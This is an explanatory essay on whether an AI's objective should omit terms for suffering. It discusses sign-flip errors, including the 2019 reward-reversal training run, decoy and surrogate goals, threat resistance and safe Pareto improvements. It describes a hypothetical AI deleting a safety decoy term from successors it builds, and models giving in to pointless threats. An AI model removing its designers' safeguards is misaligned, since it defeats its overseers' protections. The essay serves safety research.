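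In the table above, the agent can now conclude that the patient isn't in agony if nothing in the physical world depends on her agony. Running neither program has a utility of 0 instead of −8, and causing the agony lowers the utility to −8. In the ice cream example, the agent no longer has to assume that the torture is already happening inside quarks, so it can refuse. A selfish agent no longer has to care only about its best-off copy.

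Kosoy and Appel considered a change of this kind in 2021 and described it as an easy way to escape the principle. They rejected it because it breaks a rule about how an agent's conclusions should change. When the agent narrows down its beliefs or describes the world in more detail, it should rule out possibilities about which programs are running without adding new ones.

Ogren gives a small example in which the conservative version breaks this rule. There is one program, whose output is either 1 or 2, and the physical world has only one possible state. If the agent doesn't know the output, it concludes that the program definitely isn't running. If it knows that the output is 1, it concludes that the program definitely is running, because in this theory an agent can't be certain of an output unless something has computed it. More knowledge has therefore introduced a possibility that the agent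 had ruled out. The liberal version avoids this because it allows from the start that the program may be running.

If that program is a person in pain, the conservative agent makes the opposite mistake to the original agent, which sees no point in preventing suffering because it can never be sure that suffering is absent. The conservative agent can be sure there is none just because it knows too little to detect it. For example, if it has a description of a hospital that records only how many beds are full, it might conclude that none of the patients is in pain.

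Infra-Bayesian physicalism still lacks a learning theory, which Ogren describes as its largest remaining gap. Such a theory would include regret bounds, which limit how much worse an agent does than if it had known from the start which hypothesis was true. Until someone proves these bounds for the conservative version, it is unclear whether an agent that can treat suffering as bad in this way can also learn reliably where suffering occurs.

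## Arguments for leaving negative terms out

Designers may deliberately build an agent that can't treat suffering as bad because describing the worst possible outcomes in a system's objective creates risks. A bug might make the system pursue those outcomes, and an enemy might threaten to cause them.

### When an error reverses the objective

In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a powerful AI whose utility function V captures human values exactly. One wrong sign would make it maximise −V, and the best outcome under −V is the one people would hate most. He calls the risk of an outcome worse than everyone's quick death "hyperexistential". He argues that most simple goals, pursued without limit, would merely kill us because few of them require anyone to suffer, whereas maximising −V would require it.

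The four ways of scoring the patient's afternoon differ in how they respond to a reversed sign.

| Score | Content | Unconscious | Agony | Agony with a song | What the agent seeks if the sign is reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure − pain | 5 | 0 | −8 | −7 | Agony |
| Pleasure − pain + 8 | 13 | 8 | 0 | 1 | Agony |
| Pleasure only | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Unconsciousness or agony |
| Pleasure − pain, clipped at zero | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Unconsciousness or either kind of agony |

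Scoring only pleasure gives the patient some protection if the agent's objective is reversed. The reversed agent would try to prevent her pleasure but would be indifferent to her pain, though it would still hurt her if that were the easiest way to stop her enjoying anything. Adding 8 to the score gives no such protection, because the score still depends on pain.

The contrast is greater when scores add up over days and death counts as 0. If the score is pleasure minus pain, reversing it gives the agent 8 points for each day a person spends in agony, so the agent has a reason to keep her alive and suffering. If the score counts only pleasure, the reversed total can never rise above 0, and the agent would reach that maximum by killing her. It would eliminate good things but have no reason to cause pain.

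Clipping protects the patient only if the error comes after the clip. If a bug reverses the sign of the score U before clipping, the agent maximises max(0, −U), which gives agony 8 points and contentment none. A bug can also affect a single term. If a programmer enters pain with a plus sign, agony with a song scores 9 and contentment scores 5. A goods-only specification can't have this second error because it has no pain term.

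### A training run with the wrong sign

This kind of error has happened at least once. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) describes training a language model to continue book passages in a "positive and happy" way. People chose the best of four continuations, a reward model learned from their choices, and a penalty kept the language model close to ordinary English. Their instructions were to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative, even if it was cheerful.

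A change to the code then reversed the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty. In the notation used earlier, the model was in effect maximising −r − β × KL, which kept the text fluent while making it as bad as possible. The model soon wrote nothing but sexually explicit text, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when training had finished.

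An invented example shows how much the instruction about offensive text could matter. Suppose the original model writes cheerful text 30% of the time, neutral text 69% and offensive text 1%, and β is 0.5. Replacing e^(r/β) with e^(−r/β) in the earlier formula for the best policy gives these results.

| Rewards for cheerful, neutral and offensive text | Cheerful | Neutral | Offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
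| 1, 0, −3 | 1% | 14% | 85% |
| 4, 3, 0 | 1% | 14% | 85% |
| 1, 0, 0 | 5% | 93% | 1% |

The rewards in the middle row are never negative, but they lead to the same result as those above them. Only the last row, which rewards offensive and neutral text equally, prevents the reversed model from learning to produce offensive text in particular. When the sign is correct, however, that reward also doesn't train the model to prefer neutral text to offensive text.

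The 2019 run shows that a system can pursue what its designers most wanted to avoid. How it would have behaved with a reward that scored only desirable properties is unknown, because Ziegler and colleagues did not do a comparison run without the instruction. Such a run might still have produced miserable stories, since people who pick the happiest of four continuations also reveal which ones are unhappy.

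Errors can also reverse individual labels. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) uses features such as answer length to estimate how likely each recorded preference is to be backwards, because people may make more mistakes when they have more to read. Scattered mistakes weaken the training signal without reversing it. If people prefer an answer 90% of the time and 20% of labels are backwards, the answer is labeled as preferred 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the time. The recorded preference reverses only if more than half of the labels are backwards, which is more likely for one difficult kind of answer than for a whole dataset.

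### A decoy for the reversed agent

A designer could keep suffering in the utility function and add something worthless that the agent counts as worse than suffering. Yudkowsky's example is a piece of paper bearing a particular long number. The utility function becomes U = V + W, where V is the original function and W gives an enormous penalty for such paper. If a cosmic ray reversed the sign of U, the AI would fill the universe with this paper, which is no worse than filling it with paperclips.

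The penalty for paper, W, has to keep growing with the amount printed. If only the first sheet counted, a reversed agent would print one sheet and then turn to making people suffer. The error also has to reverse both V and W. If it reversed only V, the agent would maximise −V + W, so it would avoid printing paper while trying to make people suffer.

Yudkowsky rejects the decoy for a different reason. An AI with W in its utility function would realise that nobody was likely to make the paper unless an AI's utility function mentioned it, so it would have a reason to delete W from any successor it built. W could instead penalise an event that will happen at least once anyway, so that deleting W wouldn't prevent it, but W would then need a small enough weight that the AI didn't spend all its effort on preventing the event.

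Stuart Armstrong suggested a utility function that would be safe whether it was maximised or minimised. It gives 1 to one excellent outcome, −1 to a different excellent outcome and 0 to everything else. Maximising it leads to the first outcome and minimising it leads to the second, under certain assumptions about which mixtures of outcomes the agent can bring about. The function uses a negative number but has no term for harm. Agony and mild disappointment both score 0, so an agent that could reach neither excellent outcome would have no reason to prefer mild disappointment to agony.

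### Threats of suffering

An extortionist can use a utility function that measures suffering to work out what to threaten. Yudkowsky notes that the most effective threat against an agent that maximises a utility function V is to bring about the outcome where V is lowest.

Suppose the patient is content and a criminal demands something from the care robot. If the robot refuses, there is a 50% chance that he will put her in agony. If the robot's utility is pleasure minus pain, with contentment at 5 and agony at −8, refusing has an expected loss of 0.5 × (5 − (−8)) = 6.5, so the robot will hand over anything worth less than that. If it scores only pleasure, agony counts as 0 and the expected loss is 0.5 × (5 − 0) = 2.5, so the robot will give up less. Adding 8 to every value of the full utility function doesn't reduce the loss, because 0.5 × (13 − 0) is also 6.5.

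The criminal can still pressure the goods-only robot by threatening to take away the patient's pleasure. He can do this by drugging, killing or hurting her, and all three give him the same power over the robot. He may still choose to hurt her if that is easiest, but he can't get more from the robot by making the pain worse. If she is already unconscious and has no other goods to lose, threatening her gets him nothing.

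The criminal also has to know what the robot values. If he assumes that any care robot wants to prevent pain, he may make the threat anyway and carry it out when the robot refuses. Even if he understands the robot perfectly, he can threaten the patient's family instead.

Armstrong has also proposed putting a floor on the utility function to limit the size of threats. With a floor of −2, the expected loss from refusing would be 0.5 × (5 + 2) = 3.5, and the robot would still try to prevent mild pain. But, as with any clipped score, pain beyond the floor would not count.

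### Surrogate goals

A decoy goal can also deflect threats. Caspar Oesterheld proposed this in unpublished work in 2016, and Yudkowsky independently had a similar idea, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Tobias Baumann named such decoys "surrogate goals" in 2017.

In Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Alice fears that Bob will threaten to kill her unless she gives him money. She changes her utility function so that she also strongly wants to prevent the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. If Bob now threatens to make the sphere, she may still pay him, but if she refuses and he carries out the threat, nobody dies.

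Unlike a goods-only specification, this method keeps the original harm in the utility function and adds another negative term. Alice still tries to stay alive. If Bob doesn't believe that she cares about the sphere, he will threaten her life as before, and she is no worse off than she would be without the goal.

Baumann thinks a surrogate goal should make threats neither more nor less attractive. If it makes them less attractive, people who profit from threats may punish anyone who adopts it by attacking what that person originally cared about. A reward function that scores only desirable properties carries the same risk, because it takes away some of the threatener's power. Yudkowsky objects that the agent would delete the surrogate goal. Baumann replies that the agent could value keeping its new utility function for its own sake, but he admits that it is unclear how to build in such a commitment.

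Surrogate goals are also hard to make credible. Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that people usually learn what an agent wants by watching what it does. Alice avoids danger every day but should ideally spend nothing on preventing platinum spheres, so Bob has much better evidence that she cares about her life than that she cares about the spheres. Advanced AI systems might avoid this problem if others could inspect their goals directly.

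*Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) later made the idea more precise. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. In the paper's example, a target is as likely to give in to a harmless threat as to a real one that would be slightly worse for the threatener to carry out. The threatener then has a reason to switch to the harmless threat.

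Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, give an example based on the game of Chicken, in which two players each choose whether to dare or swerve. If both dare, each gets −9. The players agree in advance to play a substitute game in which every payoff v becomes 0.5v + 2.5, so the worst result is −2 for each. They can do this by agreeing that whenever both choose to dare in the substitute game, they will both dare in the real game only 5 times in 12 and both swerve otherwise. Side payments and an extra move improve the other results.

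The formula is a rescaling, so each player has the same reasons to dare or swerve as before. But unlike adding 8 to the patient's utility, which only changes the numbers assigned to the same afternoons, this agreement changes what happens to the players. It reduces the damage from conflict while letting both players still count a crash as bad, but it requires that both can make binding promises.

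A player who expects less damage from conflict may also bargain harder. If refusing to pay leads only to a platinum sphere, Alice has a reason to refuse more often. Bob may anticipate this and go back to threatening her life. DiGiovanni therefore argues that others will accept such an arrangement only if it doesn't lead to higher demands, and suggests that agents may need to adopt surrogate goals before making any other bargaining commitments.

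### Surrogate goals in language models

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) report what they believe are the first experiments on surrogate goals. They wrote 101 scenarios in which someone threatens the user. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant owner's business unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. The aim was for a model to give in to the surrogate threat exactly as often as it would have to the original.

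Simply explaining surrogate goals in the prompt worked poorly. Fine-tuning the model on suitable responses worked much better, as did using separate prompts to detect a surrogate threat, translate it into the corresponding ordinary threat and respond to the translation. The last prompt leaves out the fact that the real threat was harmless, so the model has no reason to respond more bravely than usual.

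The researchers also checked whether the models had started trying to save money from fires when nobody was making a threat. Across 1,216 such scenarios, the three-step method changed the models' behaviour by roughly 1–5%, while fine-tuning changed it by about 9%.

These results show that a model can treat a harmless threat like a real one. The experiments didn't test whether threateners would switch to harmless threats, because no threatener had a choice of which threat to make. The models, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are also old. In early tests, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend money on baking pineapple pizzas, so the researchers had to add instructions not to give in to them.

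### What the omission costs

A goods-only agent can cause suffering even without a bug or an adversary, as the care robot does with its fast lift. Its reward function would also allow it to torture people to extract something from their families if the goods it gained outweighed any it destroyed.

Whether the omission is worthwhile depends partly on how likely a reversal is. Let ε be the probability of a reversed sign, S the damage a reversed agent would do if its objective measured suffering, D the damage it would do if its objective measured only goods, and K the extra harm that a correctly working agent would cause because suffering was left out. Ignoring threats, leaving suffering out is better when

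ε(S − D) > (1 − ε)K.

If ε is one in a thousand and K is 10, S − D must be greater than 9,990. That could be true of an AI powerful enough to control everyone's future, especially if nobody could stop it after an error. This is much less plausible for a care robot or a chatbot, because people would probably notice a reversed sign quickly and switch the system off, while the ordinary harms would continue every day. Ziegler and colleagues suggest letting any data labeler halt a training run that has gone wrong, which would make S smaller without making the model indifferent to harm.

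Yudkowsky suggests that an early, powerful AI should carry out limited tasks and avoid every effect on the world that its operators haven't approved. He doesn't recommend a goods-only specification, but such an AI would avoid most harms without a list of them. Reversing its objective might make it change the world as much as possible, but the reversed objective wouldn't specify which changes hurt most. Like other penalties on impact, though, this one might miss pain that left no lasting trace.

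If people do label outcomes for such a system, he suggests using the same "bad" label for death and everything worse. The system could still learn to avoid death and, with a separate label, lesser harms such as a wrenched shoulder. It wouldn't learn which fates are worse than death, so a reversed sign couldn't direct it towards them. This gives up much less than leaving out every harm, but the loss could still matter in a nursing home. A robot that had learned only these labels would have no basis for ranking ten more days of agony as worse for a dying patient than death tonight.
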